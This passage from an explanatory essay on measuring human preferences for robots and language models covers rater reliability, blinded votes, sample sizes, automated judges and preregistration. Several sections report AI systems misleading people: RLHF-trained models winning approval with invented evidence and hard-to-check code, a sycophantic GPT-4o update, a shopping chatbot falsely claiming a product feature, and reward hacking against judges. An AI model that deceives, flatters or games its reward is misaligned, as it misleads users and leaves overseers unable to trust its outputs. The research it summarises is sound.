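Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unreliable answers in two existing collections of human ratings. One person rated the same exchange of greetings with a chatbot at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. Another gave the maximum harm rating to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and zero to a reworded version. Across pairs of requests that the researchers judged equivalent, 16.7% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points.

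They argue that some answers reflect no opinion, while people construct others on the spot from whatever stands out. These answers can affect a majority verdict. Removing the less consistent raters changed the majority judgement of harmfulness for 18.6% of requests, though the researchers leave open whether this would produce a better reward model. Someone who has never encountered a delivery robot may likewise have no view on 0.3 versus 0.5 metres until asked. B's makers can check for this by showing people some pairs twice.

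A consistent rater can still answer a different question from the one the researchers had in mind. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one person may read as informative and another as emotionally supportive. Each may answer consistently, so repeating the questions won't expose the problem, but asking the raters what they think the word means might.

People can disagree even when everyone is consistent and understands the question in the same way. If 60% of passers-by always choose B and 40% always choose A, the makers can predict a passer-by's choice correctly 60% of the time by always saying B. No reward model will do better unless the makers can tell the two groups apart. Collecting more votes would measure the 60% more precisely but wouldn't raise it. The makers could say that most passers-by prefer B, but not that passers-by as a whole do.

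Prolific, a company that sells researchers access to paid participants, recently tried to predict such choices from people's conversations with chatbots. Its *The State of HUMAINE* covers data up to June 2026 from 23,707 people in Britain and the United States, who talked to pairs of anonymised chatbots and said which they preferred. The analysts scored length, flattery, quality and other features, and had a language model judge the answers side by side. The accuracy of their predictions levelled off at about 66%.

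This limit applies to the predictors Prolific's analysts built, and may not apply to every possible predictor. The remaining third could come from people's inconsistency, or from real preferences that depend on something the features miss. The analysts say they can't tell which without asking the same people to repeat the same comparisons, and they haven't yet done so.

They also tested a kind of post hoc explanation by showing a language model which answer a person had chosen and having it explain why. The explanations sounded convincing, much as "B is more considerate" does. The analysts turned them into features, such as whether an answer commits to a recommendation, and had the conversations scored again without revealing the choices. Adding these features made the predictions 1.4 points worse.

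Age, country, education and ethnicity together explained only about 1% of the variation in how people judged, for example whether one answer won on every count or involved a trade-off. Groups can still differ on average, and some models ranked three or four places higher in one country than in the other. Prolific, which is now collecting psychological profiles of its participants, has a commercial interest in showing that it's valuable to know more about raters. But the 1% figure doesn't obviously help the company, since demographically balanced samples are a standard reason to pay for recruitment. The figure also doesn't mean that B's makers can ask just anyone, because HUMAINE didn't study roles such as customer or passer-by.

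Researchers can raise agreement by changing how they collect judgements. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI safety researchers to score research proposals, discuss their disagreements in pairs, then revise their scores. Before discussion, estimated agreement with other researchers was 53%, barely better than chance. After discussion, it was 68% for judgements that researchers held with strong confidence. Keeping only pairs of proposals with scores at least two points apart on a five-point scale left 92 pairs and raised estimated agreement to 77%.

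Baig and colleagues measured agreement with researchers from a different discussion, so the rise can't be due to discussion partners agreeing merely to be polite. Some of the disagreement had ordinary causes, such as a person misreading a proposal.

Because of the filters, the 77% also applies only to proposals that researchers felt sure of and scored far apart, not to research proposals in general. If B's makers kept only the passes that raters felt sure about, they might end up with near-collisions and lose the ordinary passes that make up most of a robot's day. The 77% is also only an estimate. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals.

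On the same 92 pairs, the language model Fable 5 matched the researchers' labels 60% of the time. Without the human figure, a reader might compare that 60% with a perfect score, which another experienced researcher wouldn't reach either.

### When people approve of the wrong thing

A careful measurement of approval can still mislead if the makers care about something other than approval. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained language models on rewards meant to reflect human judgement, then checked whether people could tell right answers from wrong ones.

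In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide whether the model was right. In the other task, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run tests on it. The raters judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which, and earned more for correct judgements. The researchers trained two versions of the question-answering model, one with a reward model built for the task and the other with a reward model built from general chatbot preferences.

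| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved, before | Wrong answers approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. After training, the models' arguments for wrong answers contained more convincing invented evidence and fewer contradictions. Their faulty programs were harder to read and passed the students' simple tests more often. The raters had good reason to look for the truth, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work in the programming task, but they still made more mistakes.

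Later work casts doubt on how the models came to behave this way. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the training software had cut the passages off after 482 tokens, although the average passage has about 5,000. They estimated that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model received no passage. Neither the reward model nor the language model could learn to recognise a correct answer, so the language model could increase its reward only by sounding persuasive.

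Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward, the full passages, a newer language model and a prompt that let the model reason first. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, which suggests that the missing text mattered a great deal. They tested only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the study with human raters. In the programming task, the software had cut off roughly 30% of the problem descriptions, but they would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of that task's result.

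*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They argue that developers with less computing power often shorten texts, and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitates people who have no time to read it. That may be true, but the original paper presented the set-up as standard practice and didn't mention these restrictions. The critique therefore weakens the paper's claim that ordinary preference training teaches models to mislead. It doesn't change the finding that people approved more of one model's answers than another's, although the answers were no more often correct.

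*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern. Preference training raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to over 80%, and on a shopping task it also increased empty rhetoric, unverified claims and other misleading language.

### The update that users liked

OpenAI had the same problem with a product. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

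According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a model update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. Before release, the standard evaluations looked good and a small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it, but some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update based on the users' reaction, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

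The testers' impression was only grade 2 evidence, and users' reactions would normally count for more. But the trial relied partly on the same kind of quick approval that had shaped the training, so it was badly suited to catching a model that had learned to win that approval. OpenAI's published guidelines for model behaviour already discouraged flattery, but its release checks included no test for it. OpenAI could have measured flattery directly, against a standard set before it saw the result.

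In a shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI says it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It would still be measuring its users' preferences, but at a later point.

### What people would want on reflection

B's makers could use these cases to argue that people's considered interests matter more than their votes. If people approve of wrong answers and flattery, customers who voted for A might just not have thought about being hit by a robot. OpenAI in effect accepted this argument when it withdrew a model that its test users had liked. But B's makers haven't measured anyone's considered interests either, so this argument also rests on a premise they haven't supported.

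If they mean what people would choose with better information, they can provide the information and ask again. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tried this with chatbots that advise shoppers. Their simulated shoppers, played by a language model, rated the advice either straight away or after seeing how the purchase turned out. The researchers scored each result separately:

- 0 if the shopper bought nothing
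- −1 if the product lacked a feature the shopper needed
- otherwise, the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid

When the chatbot was trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose but this score fell below zero. In one case, the chatbot falsely claimed that two televisions had the resolution a shopper required. Satisfaction and the score both rose when it was trained on ratings given after the outcome. The training used simulated shoppers and outcomes, but in a separate study with real participants, the chatbot trained on the later ratings also led to better purchases and higher satisfaction.

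The delivery robots' makers could let people live with A and B for a month each, tell them how many collisions and late parcels each robot had caused, and then ask which they would keep. The makers would have to choose this information fairly, since Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that what people see can shift their answers. A film of A's worst collisions would win votes for B regardless of which robot people would prefer on reflection. Someone who favours A should check the information before anyone sees it.

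The makers may instead mean that B is better for people whether or not they would choose it. That is a claim about welfare, and the evidence for it would be injuries, near-misses, stress and the cost of late deliveries. The makers would have to say in advance which of these count and how much delay a prevented injury is worth. If B prevented injuries and the added delay was acceptable, they would have a good case for using it even if informed customers and passers-by still preferred A, but they couldn't describe that case as alignment with those people's preferences.

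## Measuring the preference with people who did not train the agent

Suppose B's makers have decided that they mean the preference of passers-by. They can now run the blinded comparison that grade 5 requires. Each step below keeps something other than that preference from affecting whether B wins or loses.

1. Freeze the software and settings of both robots before any rater sees them. If the makers adjust B after the first fifty votes, those votes have become training labels, and they describe a robot that no longer exists.
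2. Draw situations at random from the trips the robots really make, start both robots from matching conditions, and keep the failed runs. Makers who choose the clips can choose the winner, which was the trouble with the hand-picked scenes in the study of aggressive driving.
3. Recruit passers-by who supplied no training labels. B's own trainers could only confirm that it had learned their habits of judgement, quirks included.
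4. Hide which robot is which, and randomise which clip appears on the left. If a fifth of raters always picked the left-hand clip and B always appeared there, B would win 60% of the votes even if nobody had a preference.
5. Allow ties, and report wins, ties and losses separately. A forced choice turns indifference into coin tosses, while a combined "better or equal" figure can hide the winner.
6. Compare B with A, the baseline that beat it on delivery time. A win over some clumsier robot would leave open whether people prefer B to A.
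7. Analyse the votes by rater and by situation. Ten votes from one person carry less information than ten votes from ten people, and an analysis that ignores this makes the result look too certain.

The choice of situations alone can reverse a result. Suppose passers-by choose B in 80% of busy corridors, where the extra room matters, and in 30% of quiet ones, where B is only slower. If a fifth of real trips are busy, B should get 40% of the votes, but a film with equal numbers of busy and quiet trips would give it 55%.

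*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) builds several of these steps into a test of robot arms at seven universities. An evaluator asks a central server for two policies and receives only their network addresses. The evaluator sets up a scene, runs both policies back to back from closely matched starting conditions, gives each a progress score from 0 to 100, and records which was better and why. *RoboColosseum* (2026) uses the same pairwise format and can direct trials towards pairs whose order is still uncertain.

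In 612 comparisons, Atreya and colleagues found that evaluators regularly gave both policies the same progress score and still clearly preferred one. This supports the general idea behind the claim by B's makers, because people saw something the score missed. But one reason evaluators gave was that the preferred robot had moved faster, which would count against B. The evaluators also worked in robotics and picked their own tasks, so their votes can't replace votes from passers-by on randomly drawn trips.

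### How many judgments to collect

The makers first have to decide how small a preference they want to be able to detect. Say they would care about a true win rate of 60%, leaving ties aside for now. They want an 80% chance of detecting it (80% power), and only a 5% chance of announcing a preference in either direction if people are evenly split. The usual approximation gives the number of independent judgments:

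n = (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4))² / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 194

The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms, and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The two square roots measure how much single votes vary under an even split and under a 60% preference. Because the difference from 50% is squared, halving it roughly quadruples the number of votes needed.

It would be wasteful to recruit 194 people for one vote each, so the makers might ask each rater to judge ten pairs. Votes from one person tend to resemble each other, since someone who dislikes waiting will dislike it every time. The within-rater correlation ρ measures this resemblance, from 0 for unrelated votes to 1 for identical ones. With m votes per rater, the makers must multiply the sample by

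1 + (m − 1)ρ = 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9

That gives about 370 judgments from 37 raters. The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption, and a small pilot would help to check it.

| True win rate for B | Independent judgments | Raters giving ten judgments each |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 783 | 149 |
| 60% | 194 | 37 |
| 70% | 47 | 9 |

The nine raters in the last row are a statistical minimum, and they could hardly represent everyone who uses a building. Ties also raise the number of raters needed, because they don't favour either robot. If a fifth of judgments were ties, 47 raters would supply about 376 decisive votes, enough to detect the 60% preference.

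Asking each rater for many more judgments is a poor substitute for recruiting more raters, because a rater's judgments may change over the course of the trials. *What Catches the Eye?* (2026), a study of infographics in which each participant completed about 12 trials, lists fatigue, early learning and changing position habits among the possible order effects.

Votes on the same clip are also correlated. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) shows that if all the judgments belong to one group with correlation ρ, they never carry more information than 1/ρ independent judgments, however many people vote. If all 370 votes concerned one pair of clips and had a correlation of 0.1, they would be worth fewer than ten independent votes as evidence about the robots in general. At the same correlation, the votes of the 20 students who watched the same two videos of *Eureka*'s humanoids would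 be worth about seven. B's makers can avoid this by filming a new pair of trips for every judgment. At 88 seconds a pair, 370 pairs take about nine hours of driving.

Small studies are common in language research as well. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) examined the most common design for human ratings at a 2019 conference, which used three workers and 100 items. Under typical conditions, this design was likely to miss differences smaller than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper's simulations used mixed-effects regression, which estimates the overall difference while allowing each rater and each item to lean one way. The same method would suit B's votes, though the makers should also report each rater's win rate so readers can see whether a few people decided the result.

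What about the invented vote in which 15 of 20 raters chose B? A 95% interval shows which true win rates are compatible with it. One standard method, due to the statistician Edwin Wilson, keeps every win rate p that satisfies

|0.75 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / 20)

The values that pass run from about 53% to 89%, so the vote is good evidence that more than half of such people prefer B, but it can't distinguish a slight majority from an overwhelming one. If the true win rate were 60%, the makers were also fairly lucky, because only about one in eight votes with 20 raters would produce 15 or more choices for B. A vote of 12 to 8 would be more typical, and it would be too close to show whether most such people prefer B.

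### When a win rate is enough

The Bradley–Terry model, which reward models use to predict choices between clips, can also rank whole systems, such as robots. Each robot has a single score, and the probability that people prefer one robot to another depends only on the difference between their scores. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. People prefer the higher-scoring robot with 60% probability if the difference is 0.41, and 75% if it is 1.10.

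With two robots, a win rate is enough. If B wins 60% of decisive votes, the fitted difference is ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41, which restates the win rate in less familiar units. The model is useful when some pairs have few or no direct comparisons, as with GPT-4.5 and o3-mini. If a third robot, C, beat B in 60% of votes, the model would predict that C beats A about 69% of the time.

B's makers could check that prediction with a direct vote, and the prediction might be wrong. People might prefer B to A for its clearance, C to B for its quietness, and A to C for its speed, a cycle that no set of scores can reproduce.

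The basic model also assumes that every comparison happens under the same conditions. Atreya and colleagues point out that when a task is very easy or very hard for both policies, preferences become nearly random, even if one policy is better overall. They added terms for task difficulty and for each policy's strengths on particular kinds of task. The resulting ranking was closer than the basic model's to the ranking from running all seven policies on every task.

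Scores can hide ties just as percentages can. *RobotArena ∞* (2025), which ranks robot policies in simulated copies of real scenes, records ties but leaves them out when fitting the model that produces its scores. As a result, 20 wins and 10 losses give the same score difference whether there were no ties or 970, even though evaluators with 970 ties rarely preferred either policy.

### Why the training reward model cannot be the judge

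If B had been trained on a reward model, using that model to compare A and B would tend to favour B, even though the model predicts human choices and takes little compute to run. Training searches for behaviour that the model scores highly, including behaviour it overrates. For example, the makers might train many versions of B and keep the top scorer. If true appeal and the model's errors are independent and normally distributed with equal variance across versions, then on average half of the winner's lead over the average version is error. Fresh raters also make mistakes, but B was not selected for its ability to exploit them.

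Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect on language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters to supply labels, fitted a second reward model, the proxy, to those labels, and then optimised a policy against the proxy. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) recounts that the gold score rose at first, roughly with the square root of the policy's statistical distance from its starting point, and then fell. Strong optimisation lowered the gold score even though the gold model had supplied every label the proxy learned from.

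A more accurate reward model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that judges that reason before answering consistently beat simpler judges on validation tasks, but their advantage shrank and often reversed once a policy was trained against them. A judge's high accuracy on old examples is therefore a weak guarantee that it will be accurate on the new ones a robot has learned to produce. For this reason, *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) scores each policy with a separate reference evaluator as well as the judge it was trained against.

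### What an automated judge must show first

A judge that had no part in training could still be useful, provided that it agrees with people about this task. High average accuracy isn't enough. Imagine that people prefer B in 60% of pairs. An automated judge gives the human answer in 90% of the pairs where people chose A, but in only 60% of those where they chose B. It is right 72% of the time, yet the win rate it reports for B is

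0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 40%

So it picks the wrong robot, and running it on a million pairs would only make the 40% more precise.

Reversals like this happen in practice. Deriu, von Däniken and colleagues (2023), in *Correction of Errors in Preference Ratings from Automated Metrics for Text Generation*, compared popular automated metrics with human evaluation of chatbots, summaries and translations. The metrics matched the human evaluations on only about half of the comparisons between systems, and in roughly 10% to 20% they favoured the opposite system. The metrics' most common error was to show a difference where people found none.

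In their remedy, human raters judge a sample, and the researchers count how often the metric gives each possible answer for each human answer, with a tie as a third outcome. They can then use these rates to calculate the true win rate from the metric's win rate. In the example above, the sample would reveal the rates of 60% and 10%, and solving 0.6p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.4 for the true win rate p gives 60%. With this kind of correction, Deriu and colleagues needed about half the usual human ratings and reached the same outcome as a purely human evaluation in 95% of cases.

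There is also a formal test of whether a language model can replace a human rater. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed the original version, which works only if the same people label every item. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, removed that condition. For each item they draw three human labels and replace one at random with the model's. They compare agreement within the two panels on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and repeat this for many resamples of the items. The model passes if, in at least 95% of the resamples, agreement falls by less than

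0.1 × (1 − human agreement)

If the human agreement is 0.4, the panel that includes the model must stay above 0.34.

Models passed in 71 of 201 pairings of a model with a dataset when given a standard prompt, and in 95 when each model used its best prompt. Results depended heavily on the task, and none of the 11 models that judged persuasiveness passed. In one collection of labelled pictures that also had correct answers, 9 combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as people, and 8 of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

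Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when human agreement is below 0.2, because people then share too little judgement for a model to preserve. Below 0.1, even a model that answers at random can pass. This matters for B because agreement was under 0.2 on most of Omar and colleagues' datasets in which people chose between generated outputs. A model can also pass by following the majority while getting a smaller group's preferences wrong, so makers who wanted it to represent both customers and passers-by would have to test it on each group.

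About 100 items are often enough for the test, but each needs at least three human labels, for a total of at least 300 judgments. B's makers need only about 370 human judgments to answer their question without an automated judge. The test would be worth the effort if they planned to compare dozens of robots, but not for a single comparison of A and B.

### Robot reward models against human rankings

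Recent tests suggest that automated judges of robots aren't ready to be used without human evaluators. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, took videos and human scores from RoboArena and checked whether three reward models ranked pairs of runs in the same order as the people who scored them, which guessing would do half the time.

| Task | Share of pairs in the human order |
|---|---|
| Picking up and placing objects | 72% to 77% |
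| Using a tool | 52% to 62% |

The models tended to reward visible progress and overlook mistakes along the way. In one video, a robot lifts a lid as instructed but knocks the lid into a bowl it was supposed to avoid, and all three models gave it high rewards. Showing one of the models examples of failed runs, with low rewards for the moments that went wrong, improved its accuracy by about 10% even on the hardest tasks.

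Even unbiased errors would increase the number of judgments needed. If a judge errs equally often in both directions and is right 77% of the time, a true win rate of 60% appears as 55.4%, and detecting it takes about 670 independent judgments instead of 194. If the judge is right only 52% of the time, it takes more than 120,000.

These accuracies may also overstate how well the method would work in a case like B's. Tian and colleagues derived the human ranking from the scores out of 100 and left out pairs with equal scores. In those pairs, Atreya's evaluators often preferred one robot for its manner, which is what B's makers are making a claim about.

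*TrustRoboReward* (2026) reports a reward model that agrees slightly better with human ratings than an earlier model does, based on 1,000 examples. The paper measures agreement with Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. The new model reached 0.42 when it scored runs singly and 0.55 when it compared them in pairs, while the earlier model reached 0.38 and 0.49. Comparing runs in pairs appears to help models as well as people, but a correlation of 0.55 still leaves considerable disagreement with the human ratings.

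### Driving scores that ignore the scene

Rule-based driving scores can be low even when the driving is acceptable. EPDMS, a widely used score, combines marks for lane keeping, collisions, progress, comfort and similar qualities. A car that crosses the line to get round roadworks loses marks, although most people would want it to cross. In *DriveJudge*, Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026) collected clips in which human drivers had scored poorly on such rules and asked people whether the driving was reasonable in the circumstances. The raters judged about 85% of the clips reasonable.

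DriveJudge uses a model that reads images and text to decide which of seven rules apply to a scene. Ordinary code then calculates the score from those rules alone. Sun and colleagues tested it in two ways:

| Test | DriveJudge | EPDMS | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores a reasonable clip above an unreasonable one | 78.9% | 57.7% | 50% |
| Picks the path that people preferred | 82.8% | 56.5% | 50% |

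Sun and colleagues collected human judgments and showed that the new score matched them better on clips it had not trained on. This is a much better way to argue that a metric is unfair than the one B's makers chose. The second result is less secure than the first because GPT-4 supplied the preferences and people only checked them, and because the researchers removed 304 of 1,166 pairs as ambiguous. If DriveJudge had guessed on those, its accuracy over all the pairs would have been about 74%.

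Sun and colleagues also scored eight automated driving systems with both DriveJudge and the rule-based EPDMS. DriveJudge gave every system a higher score, which they take as a sign that rules undervalue modern systems. But ignoring broken rules tends to raise a score, so the increase alone is weak evidence. The ranking hardly changed, with only two adjacent systems, 0.001 apart on DriveJudge, swapping places. The rules therefore explain little of why a system trailed its rivals on EPDMS. These results cover only planned paths, since DriveJudge has not yet been tested with a car that acts on its plans and faces the consequences.

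### Preference credit for failed runs

The makers also need a rule for runs in which the robot fails at its job. A benchmark from October 2026 has a strict one. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-PeRM*, give simulated robot arms household tasks together with a preference, such as moving quickly or picking up a mug by its handle. They report the success rate and the preference satisfaction separately:

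satisfaction = average over all runs of (success × d)

Success is 1 or 0, and d is 0, ¼, ¾ or 1 depending on how well the robot met the preference. A failed run scores 0, however well it matched the preference. The researchers wrote the list of 37 preferences, and software scores the runs, so the score measures whether a robot follows a stated preference rather than whether people like the result. The researchers say it can't replace human evaluation where safety matters.

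Reporting task completion and preference satisfaction separately shows when a robot does the task but ignores the person's preferences. Before any training on preferences, one model completed 97.5% of the tasks that came with a preference about motion, but its satisfaction score was 24.4%.

The rule stops a robot from earning credit by doing nothing. A delivery robot parked in a cupboard never comes near anyone, so it would get full marks for clearance if failed runs could earn credit. The rule also prevents makers from leaving failed runs out of the average.

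On the other side, the combined score mixes up two faults. Li and colleagues trained the same model in two ways, with these results on motion preferences:

| Training examples | Success | Satisfaction | Satisfaction ÷ success |
|---|---|---|---|
| With preferences only | 90.0% | 85.4% | 94.9% |
| Mixed with ordinary tasks | 66.9% | 66.1% | 98.8% |

The last column, the average satisfaction among successful runs, suggests that the second robot respected preferences at least as well as the first but failed more often. The small difference in its favour could be chance, or its successes may have come on easier tasks. By satisfaction alone, the second robot seems much worse at respecting preferences. Readers can work out the difference only because the benchmark reports both figures.

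The rule also gives every failure a zero, whether the robot stops politely without delivering the parcel or drops it on somebody's foot. Passers-by would surely distinguish between the two, so B's makers should have raters judge the failed runs.

The result also depends on what counts as success. If the makers required delivery within 45 seconds, B would fail every 48-second trip and get no credit for its wider berth, whatever passers-by thought of it. They could instead count every delivered parcel as a success and let the raters decide whether the extra eight seconds matter.

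## Writing down the preference prediction before the result is known

A blinded vote can still leave B's makers free to choose their result. If the first vote goes against B, they can film in another building, reword the question or count only the busy corridors, then publish whichever version favours it. When people are evenly split, a single vote has about a 2.5% chance of showing a statistically significant preference for B. Across ten independent votes, the chance that at least one does so is

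1 − 0.975¹⁰ ≈ 22%

Preregistration makes this kind of selection easier to spot, because readers can compare the published vote with the one the makers planned. The best time to write the plan is before training B, but makers who already know about the eight lost seconds can still write one if the real vote hasn't started.

### A plan for the delivery robots

B's makers could post the following plan on AsPredicted or OSF Registries, two sites that record the date of each submission.

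1. In earlier trips, A averaged 40 seconds and B averaged 48. We had planned to judge B by delivery time, and thought of passing distance only afterwards. In a pilot, six passers-by tried two wordings of our question. We will discard their votes.
2. On new trips, we expect B to take about 8 seconds longer than A, and we will accept up to 12. If the difference is larger, we will report that B was too slow, whatever the votes.
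3. We expect passers-by to choose B in about 60% of decisive votes, meaning those that are not ties.
4. Our raters will be 37 adults who regularly use the building, do not work for us and supplied no training labels. For each judgment, we will pick a delivery at random from a month's list and film both robots attempting it.
5. Raters will watch both trips in random order, without knowing which robot is which, and answer "Which robot would you rather have in this corridor?" or call a tie. Our primary measure is B's share of decisive votes. We will report ties separately.
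6. We will exclude a judgment only if a video fails to play. Failed deliveries stay in.
7. Each rater will continue until they have cast ten decisive votes or seen 30 pairs. We will not count any votes until the last rater has finished.
8. We will test the result against an even split at the 5% level, assuming a within-rater correlation of 0.1, or the correlation in the votes if that is higher. At 0.1, B needs at least 211 of 370 votes for us to say that passers-by prefer it. With 159 or fewer, we will say that they prefer A. Anything in between is unclear.

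The 12-second limit needs a reason, such as an earlier survey of how much delay people would accept for B's extra room.

The makers wait until the end to count because each early count is another chance to stop when the result looks significant only by luck. If they checked at five evenly spaced points and stopped at the first significant result, their risk of announcing a preference that doesn't exist would rise from 5% to about 14%.

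They also commit to a sentence for each possible outcome:

| | Preference for B higher | Preference unclear | Preference for B lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric lower (B is slower) | "B is slower than A, and passers-by prefer B." | "B is slower than A, and we found no clear preference." | "B is slower than A, and passers-by prefer A." |
| Metric not lower | "We found no loss of speed, and passers-by prefer B." | "We found no loss of speed and no clear preference." | "We found no loss of speed, and passers-by prefer A." |

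The part of each sentence about preference is the same in both rows, so the makers can't use B's slowness as evidence that people like it. In their original write-up, they would have called B "more aligned" in any of the three cells in the top row.

### Reading a result of 214 votes

Suppose B again takes 8 seconds longer than A, and wins 214 of the 370 decisive votes, or 57.8%. The makers then calculate z, the distance from an even split in standard errors:

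z = (0.578 − 0.5) / √(0.25 × 1.9 / 370) ≈ 2.2

The 1.9 allows for the similarity between votes from the same rater. The result is beyond the 5% limit of 1.96, so the makers publish the sentence in the top left cell. Without the 1.9, z would have been about 3.0, and the evidence would have looked much stronger than it was. An evenly split population would produce a z that extreme only about 0.3% of the time, compared with about 3% for the corrected figure.

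The 95% interval for B's true win rate runs from about 51% to 65%. It includes the 60% that the makers predicted, but also a bare majority, so they can't claim that passers-by strongly prefer B. If the votes had shown a correlation of 0.2, z would have been 1.8 and the verdict from the same 214 votes would have been unclear, so the makers need to set the rule for the correlation before they see who is winning.

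### Experiments that take seconds to rerun

Filming hundreds of trips takes hours, which discourages B's makers from repeating the vote until they like the answer, but someone testing a language model can change the prompt and rerun the experiment in seconds. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, lists 31 points at which researchers can steer such an experiment towards the result they want. These include choosing the model, wording the prompt, handling refusals, setting the number of retries and choosing which outcome to report.

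Another setting to fix in advance is how much reasoning the agent may do. Andon Labs reported Opus 4.8's results in the vending-machine simulation at both "High" and "Max" effort, but a tester who wanted to show that good conduct costs money could have reported only the worse one.

To demonstrate the problem, Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of an initial number to pull later estimates towards it. Combining nine models with different prompts, questions, anchors and rules for outliers gave 2,430 defensible versions of the experiment. On an index where 0 means no anchoring and people typically score 0.3 to 0.6, the results ranged from below 0 to above 1. A researcher could have reported human-like anchoring, no anchoring or estimates that moved away from the initial number. The range alone doesn't show how common each result was, and Vaccaro draws no conclusion about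 whether language models anchor.

Under Vaccaro's template, researchers record the exact model version, the full prompts, the settings, the rules for unusable answers, the primary outcome and the statistical test. If another language model grades the answers, they record its version and prompt too. They also disclose their pilot work, including how many prompts they tried. Researchers who plan to compare several models or prompts list all of them in advance and report every result.

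Vaccaro quotes Horton and colleagues, who wrote in 2023 that they could see little benefit in preregistering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that the low cost makes preregistration more necessary, because it makes searching for a result so easy. But researchers can search first and then register the version that gave the result they wanted. The template includes a statement that data collection has not begun, but a dishonest researcher could sign it falsely.

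### Registering for a model that does not exist yet

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) describes a protocol against p-hacking, which means adjusting an analysis until it reaches statistical significance. Researchers develop their procedure on current models, then register it with a rule for which future models qualify. They run the final analysis on the first qualifying model to come out. Because that model hasn't been released when they register the procedure, they can't search for a result on it beforehand.

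Thomas and colleagues tested the protocol on two tasks with known answers. In one, models labelled 100 peer reviews from 2020 as written by a person or by AI. The researchers assumed that people had written all of them, since public chatbots came later. In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day was lower in calories. The later day was lower about half the time. The researchers tried 11 configurations of prompts and settings, some worded to encourage a false conclusion. They counted a configuration as manipulating a model if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI, or chose the later day in at least 53% of the pairs.

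They registered their plan on 25 March 2026, and the first qualifying model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Seven configurations across the two tasks had manipulated the previous model, GPT 5.4, and six of them did not manipulate Grok 4.20. Across all 20 models in the study, the manipulation failed to carry over to the next model in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews (73.9%) and 32 of 44 for the diaries (72.7%).

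On the diary task, chance could explain much of this. Of the 184 usable combinations of model and configuration, 44 (24%) reached the 53% line. A configuration that had just reached the line reached it again on the next model 27% of the time, so an earlier success barely predicted a later one. The protocol still helps guard against lucky results because it forces researchers to repeat the test. These figures are weaker evidence that it would stop a prompt that reliably misleads models. A false result was also still fairly likely because the line was so close to 50%. With 100 pairs, a one-sided test at the 5% level would require 59%.

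To check that the safeguard didn't also block true findings, Thomas and colleagues resampled the diaries so that the later day really was lower more often. A test with the next model detected the effect about as often as a repeat with the same model did. Waiting for a new model would have taken a median of about ten days.

If B's makers wanted an automated judge to compare many robots, they could use the protocol by registering the judge's instructions before the next suitable model came out. They could also adapt the protocol to test a claim that their training method produces robots people prefer. They would register the plan, train a new copy of B from a different random starting point, and put that copy to the vote, so that the claim didn't rest on a lucky first copy.

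### One plan before training and another before testing

Training a robot involves trial and error, so its makers can't describe the finished system on the first day. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) deals with this by dividing the plan into two forms. Researchers complete the first before training, and it covers the question, outcome, data, measures of success and baselines. They complete the second after training but before testing the model on held-out data. In it, they describe the final model, state whether they have already looked at the test data, and list any changes to the first form. B's makers could specify the passers-by and the voting procedure in the first form, then identify the frozen version of B in the second.

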